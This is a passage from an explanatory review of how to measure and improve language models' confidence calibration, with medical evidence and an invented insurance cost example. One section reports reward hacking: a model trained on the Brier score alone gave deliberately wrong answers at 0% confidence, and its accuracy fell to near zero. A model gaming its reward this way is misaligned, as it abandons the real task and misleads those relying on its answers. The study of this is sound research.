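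Gemma 3 1B's ECE fell to 0.030, but its AUROC was only 0.516, so its confidence barely distinguished the quarter of its answers that were right from those that were wrong.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties. In the example above, pooling the answers at 80% and 90% removes an ordering that was wrong more often than right. But ties also discard detail. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases only one level remained, so the answers could no longer be ranked by confidence.

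*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared these corrections with a separate judge model trained on graded answers. The test used 1,953 answers that seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, gave to difficult questions.

| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
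| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Trained judge | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Platt scaling removed almost 90% of the calibration error, but the resulting Brier score of 0.232 is not much better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. The judge had a higher ECE but was far more useful, because it read the question and the answer, which gave it information that the stated confidence lacked.

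Part of the judge's advantage may not carry over to a hospital or a bank. Telling it which model and which set of questions an answer came from raised its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.863, but real cases don't come from a named benchmark. On four models it hadn't seen in training, its ECE was 0.213 to 0.296, and Platt scaling on 100 graded answers cut this to between 0.066 and 0.081. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained similar judges for twelve older models. Some of these judges also read other models' answers to the same question. The judges beat stated confidence most of the time, but no method was best in every case.

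One way to improve the ranking with fewer resources is to fit a single correction to two signals, such as stated confidence and agreement. The graded answers then determine how much weight each signal gets, whereas a simple average weights them equally. Fitting a separate correction for each kind of question can also help, because a 90% on a routine case can then be adjusted differently from a 90% on a hard one. The correction also has to be fitted to the specific model. On the 14 combinations where temperature scaling was workable, Shen got an average ECE of 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each model and task.

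### Rewarding a model for honest probabilities

Training can improve both calibration and ranking, because it changes the model that produces the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. With y as the mark and q as the stated confidence,

reward = y − (q − y)²

A wrong answer with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81, and one with 10% confidence gets −0.01. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p). This is largest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

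The correctness term is essential because the Brier score alone favours deliberately wrong answers. Under that score, the best average reward for an answer is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 when p is 0.7, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. Keeping the correctness term but doubling the weight of the Brier score still makes a deliberately wrong answer earn more on average whenever p is below one half. On one set, this cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On another it made almost no difference, so the incentive doesn't always take effect.

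Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two relevant ones. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including ones on trivia, maths and graduate-level science.

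| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths instead, the expected calibration error was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

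### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (May 2026), Yu, Niu and colleagues trained models to make fewer of the repeated errors that sampling can't detect. For each training question, the model writes eight answers, and another model judges which of them mean the same thing. A right answer earns 1 point plus a bonus based on the share of the other seven that match it. A wrong answer earns only a bonus, based on the share that don't match it. In both cases, the share is multiplied by a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

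Suppose five of the eight answers are right, two share the same mistake, and one makes a different mistake. With a bonus weight of 1, each right answer earns 1 + 4/7 = 1.57, the two matching errors earn 6/7 = 0.86 each, and the other error earns 1. The model therefore learns to give consistent answers when it is right and varied answers when it is wrong. Like the Brier score, the bonus only works alongside the reward for correctness. One model's accuracy fell to about 3% when it was trained on the bonus alone.

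Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, without the accompanying paragraphs, and calculated confidence from the semantic entropy of 16 samples. For comparison, they trained the models with the reward from Damani and colleagues and used the models' stated confidence. The table averages the results over HotpotQA and three unfamiliar datasets.

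| Model | Measure | No extra training, sampled | Trained with Brier reward, stated | Trained with agreement reward, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | 0.173 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.702 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ECE | 0.259 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.703 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | ECE | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.130 |
| Mistral 7B | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.805 |

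The comparison between the two sampled columns is fair and shows a clear gain. The comparison with stated confidence is less fair because AUROC measures how well the sampled methods' scores pick out questions on which at least half of the 16 answers were right, but how well stated confidence picks out single answers that were right.

A user of a model trained this way still has to sample. The answers were short, so this didn't necessarily use many tokens. The 16 samples from Qwen took 199 tokens per question, including the prompt, while one reply with reasoning and a stated confidence took 641. But comparing 16 answers in pairs takes another 120 judgements. Fewer samples may be enough, since on HotpotQA the trained Llama model had an AUROC of about 0.90 with eight samples, while the original model reached only 0.74 with 32.

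### Teaching a model its own success rate

If a model could learn to state in one reply what ten samples would reveal, the user would not need to draw the samples. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this in April 2026 on Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum and had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia. Cacioli preregistered the study, filing the method and the criteria for success in advance.

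The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli then fine-tuned it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Ten identical wrong answers get 5%, so the target reflects the model's success rate rather than its agreement rate, and computing it requires graded answers.

The test failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy dropping from 57.2% to 49.6%. The training plan included only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all of those questions had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by outputting 95% every time.

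Cacioli then ran an unplanned second experiment with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points below the original model's. The model nearly always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. Recalibration could replace the two numbers with 22% and 77%, but then no answer would pass a 90% threshold.

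Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. The difference does not measure what a user would lose by asking instead of sampling, because the 0.999 comes from separating questions the model always gets right from those it always gets wrong, which requires the answer key. The result comes from one small model and one training run, so it is more a reason to repeat the experiment than to rely on the method.

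### Is a trained model evidence for prompting?

Prompting alone may well be enough to get calibrated uncertainty from a model trained by Damani and colleagues, if the questions are like those in its training.

The good calibration comes mostly from the training, however. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to analyse uncertainty to the model rewarded only for correctness, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. These results are good evidence that a stated number can be a calibrated probability, but they don't support the claim that prompting alone is enough for any capable model. Graded answers are still necessary, but the developer has collected them instead of the user.

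They also came from the developer's questions, so a hospital can't assume the training covered its cases. If it has graded answers of its own, it can apply a Platt correction on top of whatever the developer did.

### Guarantees for sampled answers

Conformal calibration produces a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including a right one, whereas recalibration produces an estimate that may be wrong. Mouzouni applies conformal calibration to repeated samples. For each graded question, the user ranks the sampled answers by frequency and notes the rank of the first acceptable one.

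Suppose there are 99 graded questions. The most common answer is acceptable on 85 of them. The first acceptable answer is the second most common on 7 and the third most common on 3, and no sample is acceptable on the other 4. For a 90% guarantee, the user takes the 90th smallest of the 99 ranks, which is 2, and keeps the two most common answers to every new question. If the new question is like the graded ones, its rank is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest.

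When all ten samples agree, there is no second answer to keep. So if the required rank is above 1, the method attaches a warning to every unanimous question that the right answer may not be among the samples. These are the questions that a user would most like to handle without review. The warnings still satisfy the guarantee, which is that at least 90% of the time, the set will either contain an acceptable answer or carry a warning.

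A user avoids the warnings only if the most common answer alone is right often enough to meet the guarantee. In the example, it is for guarantees of up to 85%. Across Mouzouni's tests, the corresponding limit ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1 nano on exam questions to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA. A 99% guarantee would have put a warning on every unanimous answer in these tests.

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so it doesn't apply separately to patients with unusual conditions. If 80% of a clinic's cases are routine and the method succeeds on 98% of them, it can succeed on only 58% of the rest and still meet the 90% target.

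Shen's certificate estimates an upper limit on the share of accepted answers that will be wrong, which is more relevant to the decision to act or review. It adds a margin to the error rate among graded answers above a threshold, to allow for chance and for having tried several thresholds. With 200 graded answers, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and task could be certified to have an error rate below 20%, and none below 10%.

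Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same mixture as the graded ones. Suppose the clinic starts to receive more referrals, and half of its cases are now unusual. If the success rates stay at 58% for unusual cases and 98% for the rest, the overall rate drops from 90% to 78%, even though the model hasn't changed. A new model version or a reworded prompt can also break the assumption.

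Shen tested such a change by choosing thresholds on the science questions to keep errors below 20%, then applying them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B still exceeded it by about 30 points after a separate temperature correction for each task, because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A user could not have detected this from the confidence scores alone and would have needed graded answers from the new cases.

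## Evidence from medical prediction

Among high-stakes fields, medicine has the most direct tests of stated and sampled confidence. On written exam questions, the stated confidence of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by about 6 percentage points on average. On ultrasound cases, it was off by 18 and 34 points, respectively.

### Exam questions in many specialties

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. The questions covered 20 specialties, with 100 questions each. Each model answered each question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 in a second call. The table gives averages over the specialties.

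| Model | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 is easy to reach at such high accuracy. A model that got 88.6% right and always stated 95% confidence would have an ECE of 0.064. Boie and colleagues give no AUROC, so their results don't show how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A Brier score alone can also fail to show this. For GPT-4o on American licensing questions, Bentegeac and colleagues found Brier scores of 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability, although token probability ranked the answers much better.

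Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of this spread is noise. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 2.4 points on average, and sorting the answers into bins adds more error to the ECE. These two effects are too small to explain an error of 14 points.

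Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found similar variation in ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy over ten samples was the most reliable signal overall, but its quality depended on the specialty and question type. The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B answered the most procedure questions correctly (71.5%), but its confidence on those questions was the worst calibrated and the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had the best ranking but was among the worst calibrated.

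They also looked for a signal that takes less compute in the chains of thought of two reasoning models. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait", then fitted a regression on graded answers to turn the three counts into a confidence score. This method performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed only one reply. It requires graded answers and a chain of thought that the user can read.

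### The same models on ultrasound cases

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, used 94 quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society, each with images, a short patient note and a set of possible diagnoses. Four models each answered every case 20 times and stated a confidence each time. In this study, the hybrid score for an answer is the share of replies that gave it multiplied by the average confidence stated in those replies. Stated confidence in the table comes from the first reply alone.

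| Model | ECE: stated | ECE: agreement | ECE: hybrid | AUROC: stated | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-5 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

GPT-5 got 67% of these cases right on its first reply and Claude got 49%, while both got about 90% of the exam questions right. Their confidence fell much less than their accuracy, as it did for other models on hard questions.

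The hybrid score had the lowest ECE for every model, partly because it multiplies the share of samples that agree by their average stated confidence. If 16 of 20 samples agree and their average stated confidence is 90%, the hybrid score is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. The product can't be higher than either factor, so it corrects some of the overconfidence, whereas averaging the two can add to it. For a model that was already well calibrated, the product would often be too low.

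The evidence on ranking is less clear. The hybrid beat the first stated confidence by a wide margin only for Gemini 3 Pro, where the 95% intervals don't overlap (0.731 to 0.920 for the hybrid, 0.439 to 0.625 for the first stated confidence). For Claude, the single stated confidence ranked answers best. Han and colleagues also devised the hybrid after collecting the answers, so it needs a test on new cases.

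About ten samples were enough for stable results. Ten replies from GPT-5 took an average of 16 minutes of total processing time per case, although a few stalled calls inflated that figure.

### Open models on radiology images

Byun and colleagues found that all eight open models they tested, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, were overconfident on three sets of questions about medical images. Even when the researchers measured confidence by agreement across 20 samples, it exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Using a larger model didn't fix this. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 65% right and the 2-billion-parameter version 56%, but both were overconfident by 30 points.

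Changing the prompt to use step-by-step reasoning, a penalty for mistakes, hedging words or a rating in a second call didn't reliably help either. Asking for several guesses helped somewhat on open questions, where it lowered the average ECE of stated confidence in the three mid-sized models from 0.419 to 0.356. Confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of about 36 percentage points.

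The next table compares the two signals in those three models. Its calibration error is computed like ECE but with an equal number of answers in each bin, because most of an overconfident model's answers fall into one or two of ECE's usual bins.

| Model and questions | Error: agreement | Error: stated | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, closed | 0.214 | 0.180 | 0.551 | 0.600 |
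| InternVL3-8B, closed | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.663 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, closed | 0.165 | 0.371 | 0.598 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, open | 0.400 | 0.363 | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| InternVL3-8B, open | 0.228 | 0.352 | 0.764 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, open | 0.256 | 0.539 | 0.706 | 0.603 |

Agreement between samples was better calibrated than stated confidence on average, and Byun and colleagues conclude that sampling is the better calibrated approach. But for Qwen3-VL-8B, stated confidence was better calibrated on both kinds of question and also ranked answers better. A hospital using this model that chose sampling because of the average would have generated 20 samples and got a worse measure of confidence.

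Platt scaling, which refits the scores to graded answers, made far more difference than any prompt. It cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed ones. When the error on open questions was computed with groups of equal size, it was 0.100 after scaling, so the corrected scores may be off by more than 0.042. Scaling did not change how the scores ranked the answers, and the average AUROC on open questions stayed at 0.642.

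### Checking whether an answer rests on the image

A model can answer a question about an X-ray without relying much on the X-ray. If most training questions that mention an enlarged heart have the answer "yes", the model may say "yes" with high confidence whatever the image shows. Byun and colleagues therefore added a second signal. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy that keeps the medical content. An existing method, VASE, groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two sets and computes an entropy. A higher entropy means the answer is less likely to be based on the image.

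A correction fitted on graded answers then combines the stated confidence c with the image score h:

corrected confidence = σ(a × c + b × h + d)

Suppose the fit gives a = 2, b = −1.5 and d = 0. An answer with 90% stated confidence and an image score of 1.5 gets σ(1.8 − 2.25) = 39%. An answer with 70% stated confidence and an image score of 0.2 gets σ(1.4 − 0.3) = 75%. The second answer now ranks above the first, which Platt scaling on stated confidence alone could not achieve.

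On open questions, this raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 0.101 on average over the eight models. Fitting it on 10 to 25 graded answers gave most of the benefit, and using more than 200 added little. On closed questions it hardly helped, because the image score was only weakly related to whether a yes-or-no answer was right. The gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" worked better on these questions for two of the mid-sized models.

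The method needs 20 samples per question, so it no longer has the low compute requirements of prompting alone. Some of its benefit comes from the sampling itself. For the three mid-sized models on open questions, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.642, compared with 0.713 for semantic entropy alone and 0.739 for stated confidence combined with the image score.

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small models to account for the image when stating their confidence. They showed each training question in four versions, combining either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or replacements. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became its target confidence. Another term in the training made differences in confidence match differences in accuracy. For example, if blacking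 out the image lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%, confidence should also fall by 50 percentage points.

For MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, average ECE over three sets of questions fell from 0.416 to 0.155, and average AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.693. A competing method that combined five sampled replies did worse, with an ECE of 0.280 and an AUROC of 0.603. Results differed greatly between the sets. The last column again gives the Brier score for always stating the overall accuracy, in this case the trained model's.

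| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier after | Brier with one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.257 | 0.179 |

After training, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well on familiar questions, though its ECE got slightly worse. On PMC-VQA, the trained confidence was barely more useful than a fixed number. On MedXpertQA, where the model got 23% of questions right, the trained confidence was worse than a fixed number and ranked answers no better than chance. Training made the model less overconfident on hard questions, but its confidence still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones there.

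### Diagnosing from part of a case

Exam questions usually contain the facts needed to answer them, but patients often don't provide the facts needed for a diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) cites a survey of 32 American clinics in which 13.6% of primary care consultations had missing clinical information.

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 ways of measuring a model's confidence as it sees more of a case. Ten use token probabilities, 13 use repeated samples and four ask the model. They gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 the first 1% of each case (a single exchange or sentence), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of it. At each step the model named a diagnosis without seeing any options. The cases came from DDXPlus (synthetic patients), MediTOD (doctor–patient dialogues) and MedQA (licensing exam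 questions). The table shows the AUROC of the best method of each type and of the paper's new method.

| Model and cases | Asking | Sampling | Token probabilities | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.670 | 0.652 | 0.593 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.636 | 0.628 | 0.560 | 0.687 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.641 | 0.685 | 0.766 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.682 | 0.622 | – | 0.795 |
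| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.628 | 0.593 | – | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.642 | 0.667 | – | 0.690 |

Prompting beat sampling on two of the three datasets and lost on the third, for both models. Most of the differences are small, and the comparison favors sampling because it uses the best of 13 sampling methods but the best of only four prompting methods. None of the existing methods came near the AUROC a clinic would want, especially with GPT-4.1.

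Ren and colleagues also measured whether average confidence rose with accuracy over the six steps. For GPT-4.1's stated confidence, the correlation was at least 0.98 on all three sets. This is weak evidence of calibration. If accuracy rose in even steps from 10% to 60% while confidence rose in even steps from 90% to 95%, the correlation would be 1, but the model would be overconfident by 35 to 80 points. They don't report calibration error, so the study can't show whether any of these scores is a usable probability.

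One criticism of existing methods is that none of them checks whether the model has enough information. If a patient reports only a fever, flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model trained on many cases of flu may answer "flu" in every sample, giving 100% agreement. Asking the model for its confidence has a similar weakness. Given stomach pain and fever, it may answer "food poisoning" with high confidence because the diagnosis fits the symptoms, although appendicitis fits them too.

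A calibrated probability would already account for the missing facts. If 40% of patients who report only a fever have flu, 40% is the right confidence in flu. But a doctor can't decide what to do next from that number alone. When confidence is low because the patient has said little, asking another question may resolve the uncertainty. When it is low despite a full history and test results, the patient may need a specialist.

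The new method, MedConf, compares the patient's information with the symptoms expected for a diagnosis. The model first produces a diagnosis, such as appendicitis. A search then finds 15 relevant passages in medical texts, and the model uses them to list the expected symptoms and how important each one is. It marks each symptom as supported or contradicted by what the patient said, or as missing, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100 based on those marks. In the paper's example, stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever support appendicitis, but other decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is 30.

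MedConf ranked diagnoses better than the older methods in all six comparisons. Much of the gain seems to come from the medical texts. Without them, its AUROC for Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus was 0.670, the same as for plain stated confidence. (The paper gives the full method's result in this setting as 0.722 in one table and 0.772 in another.)

The researchers also used each score to determine when a simulated doctor should stop asking questions and give a diagnosis. With stated confidence, consultations averaged 25 utterances and 36% of the diagnoses were right. MedConf reached the same accuracy in 18 utterances, while agreement reached 30% accuracy in 18. These lengths depend on the thresholds, since a score that tends to be higher passes a given threshold sooner. Even with the two more accurate scores, nearly two thirds of the diagnoses were wrong, so none of these systems was ready to diagnose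 patients.

A second test of missing information is harder to interpret. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings to 500 MedMCQA questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest warning lowered average confidence only from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5 and from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers treat these small drops as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but a calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence, because the questions themselves hadn't changed and neither model became less accurate.

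They then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 chose it 19.2% of the time. However, GPT-5 lowered its average confidence to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A user who acted only on answers above 80% confidence would therefore have acted on fewer wrong answers with GPT-5, even though it chose the "insufficient information" option about half as often. One limitation is that the test left every fact about the patient in place, so a model that could identify the right answer from those facts would have had no good option to choose.

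### How clinicians respond to confidence and advice

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode only 1.7% of an AI system's predictions when it showed 90 to 99% confidence. Overriding so few is sensible if the confidence is calibrated. But if a system showed 95% confidence for diagnoses that were right 75% of the time, 25 of every 100 would be wrong, and clinicians overriding at that rate would catch at most two of them.

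Wrong advice can also lead clinicians away from the right answer. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence didn't track the AI's accuracy, so they had little sense of when its suggestions were wrong.

Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) made the opposite mistake, switching only 10% of the time when their first decision was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Seeing a well-calibrated confidence might have persuaded them to switch more often, but there is little evidence that such displays work. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) found only one experiment that measured trust directly.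 Participants trusted a familiar scoring rule for strep throat slightly more than a tool that displayed the AI's performance figures. The AI was always right, so the experiment couldn't show whether the figures helped anyone catch an error.

### What benchmarks leave out

Test questions don't contain diseases in the proportions that a clinic sees, and this alone can ruin calibration. Suppose a model detects 90% of the patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a test where half the patients have the disease, 90% of its positive findings are right. In a clinic where 2% have it, the model would detect 18 of the 20 patients with the disease in every 1,000, but it would also wrongly flag 98 of the 980 without it. Only 18 of its 116 positive findings, or 16%, would be right. A confidence of 90% in a positive finding would be calibrated in the test and much too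 high in the clinic, although the model is equally accurate in both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out.

The tests' format also makes them easier to mark than real work. Han and colleagues had to leave out the 236 of 330 quiz cases that had no answer options. When models write freely, their confidence may be less informative. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), which tested older models on explanations for patients, found a correlation of at most 0.124 between stated certainty and accuracy. The models presented 88% of the worst errors with high confidence.

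Good results on test cases don't guarantee better care either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement.

Few studies ask a language model to predict what will happen to real patients. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) compares a model's predictions with those of intensive care specialists. At several stages, the model estimated each patient's risk of a dangerous shortage of blood to the brain, which can develop after a certain kind of brain haemorrhage. The researchers call its calibration limited but acceptable, with a slight tendency to overestimate risk in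 the later stages. The model rated fewer of the patients who developed the complication as low risk than the specialists did. But it also rated fewer patients as low risk overall, including those who stayed well, so this advantage came from greater caution and not from telling the two groups apart better.

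## Testing whether a method is adequate for a given use

Published results can't settle whether a confidence score is good enough for a particular hospital or bank, because calibration changes with the questions, the prompt and the model. The user has to test the method on their own cases, in this order:

1. Work out the threshold, 1 − r/L, from the cost of a review and the cost of an error.
2. Draw a random sample of real cases, run them through the exact system that will be in use, and have someone mark the answers right or wrong.
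3. Count the errors among the answers at or above the threshold.
4. If there are too many, add a second sample or correct the scores with graded answers, and check again on new cases.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of case changes.

The first method to check is a single stated confidence, because it takes the least computation. If it passes, the user does not need to draw more samples.

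### An invented case

In an invented example, an insurer asks a model whether its policies cover each of 1,000 claims, and the model gets 150 wrong. An error costs $1,000 and a review costs $20. Reviewers catch every error in the claims they check, and the cost of running the model is small enough to ignore. A review is therefore worth its cost when the model's answer has less than a 98% chance of being correct (1 − 20/1,000).

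| Method | Claims not reviewed | Errors among them | Error rate | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | – | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Stated confidence | 900 | 90 | 10% | $90,000 | $2,000 | $92,000 |
| With a second sample | 750 | 30 | 4% | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| With a correction | 500 | 5 | 1% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |

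Relying on stated confidence costs more than four times as much as reviewing every claim. A second sample improves the ranking considerably, so reviewers see 120 of the 150 errors instead of 60. AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.82 if we count only whether each answer passes or goes to review. Each claim that skips review saves $20, so the insurer can afford one error per 50 such claims. The method is still inadequate because it lets through one per 25.

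The two-sample score ranked the answers well enough, but its values were too high. In the last row, the insurer has corrected them, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged but sends 250 more to review. Reviewing these 250 answers costs $5,000 and catches 25 errors that would have cost $25,000, so the correction accounts for the whole $20,000 improvement.

An average error rate of 1% can also hide a higher error rate among claims just above the threshold. If four of the five remaining errors were among the 100 least confident claims that passed, reviewing those 100 would cost $2,000 and prevent $4,000 of losses. The insurer should check that group separately if it has enough graded answers.

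### How many graded answers the check needs

If the true error rate above the threshold is e, the chance of finding no errors in n graded answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the bound is about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is at most 2% takes 150 answers with no errors, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 3,000. Each error found increases the number of answers needed.

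| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Answers needed for 2% | Answers needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 150 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 237 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 315 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 526 | 10,510 |

Only answers above the threshold count towards n. If half of all cases pass, getting 150 such answers requires grading about 300 randomly sampled cases.

The corrected score in the invented case just misses this standard, because five errors in 500 answers give an upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate. The insurer's method is probably adequate, but the insurer needs more graded answers to show it.

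A good method can also fail a small test by chance. If the true error rate is 1%, half the insurer's limit, 150 answers will contain no errors only 22% of the time. With 1,000 answers above the threshold, the test allows up to 12 errors, and the same method passes about 79% of the time. It is therefore sensible to plan for several hundred answers above the threshold, preferably 1,000, unless the method makes almost no errors.

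In Mouzouni's tests, the lower bound on accuracy was further below the estimate when the sample was smaller. With 82 graded programming problems, the estimated accuracy of GPT-4.1's most common answer was 69.9%, and the 95% lower bound was 61.4%. With 500 maths problems, the estimate was 94.6% and the lower bound was 92.9%.

At $20 a review, 3,000 graded answers cost $60,000. An organisation that already reviews every case gets them at no extra cost, as long as it records the model's answer and confidence with the reviewer's decision. This saving is a good reason to run a new system alongside full review at first.

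### Trying several thresholds or methods

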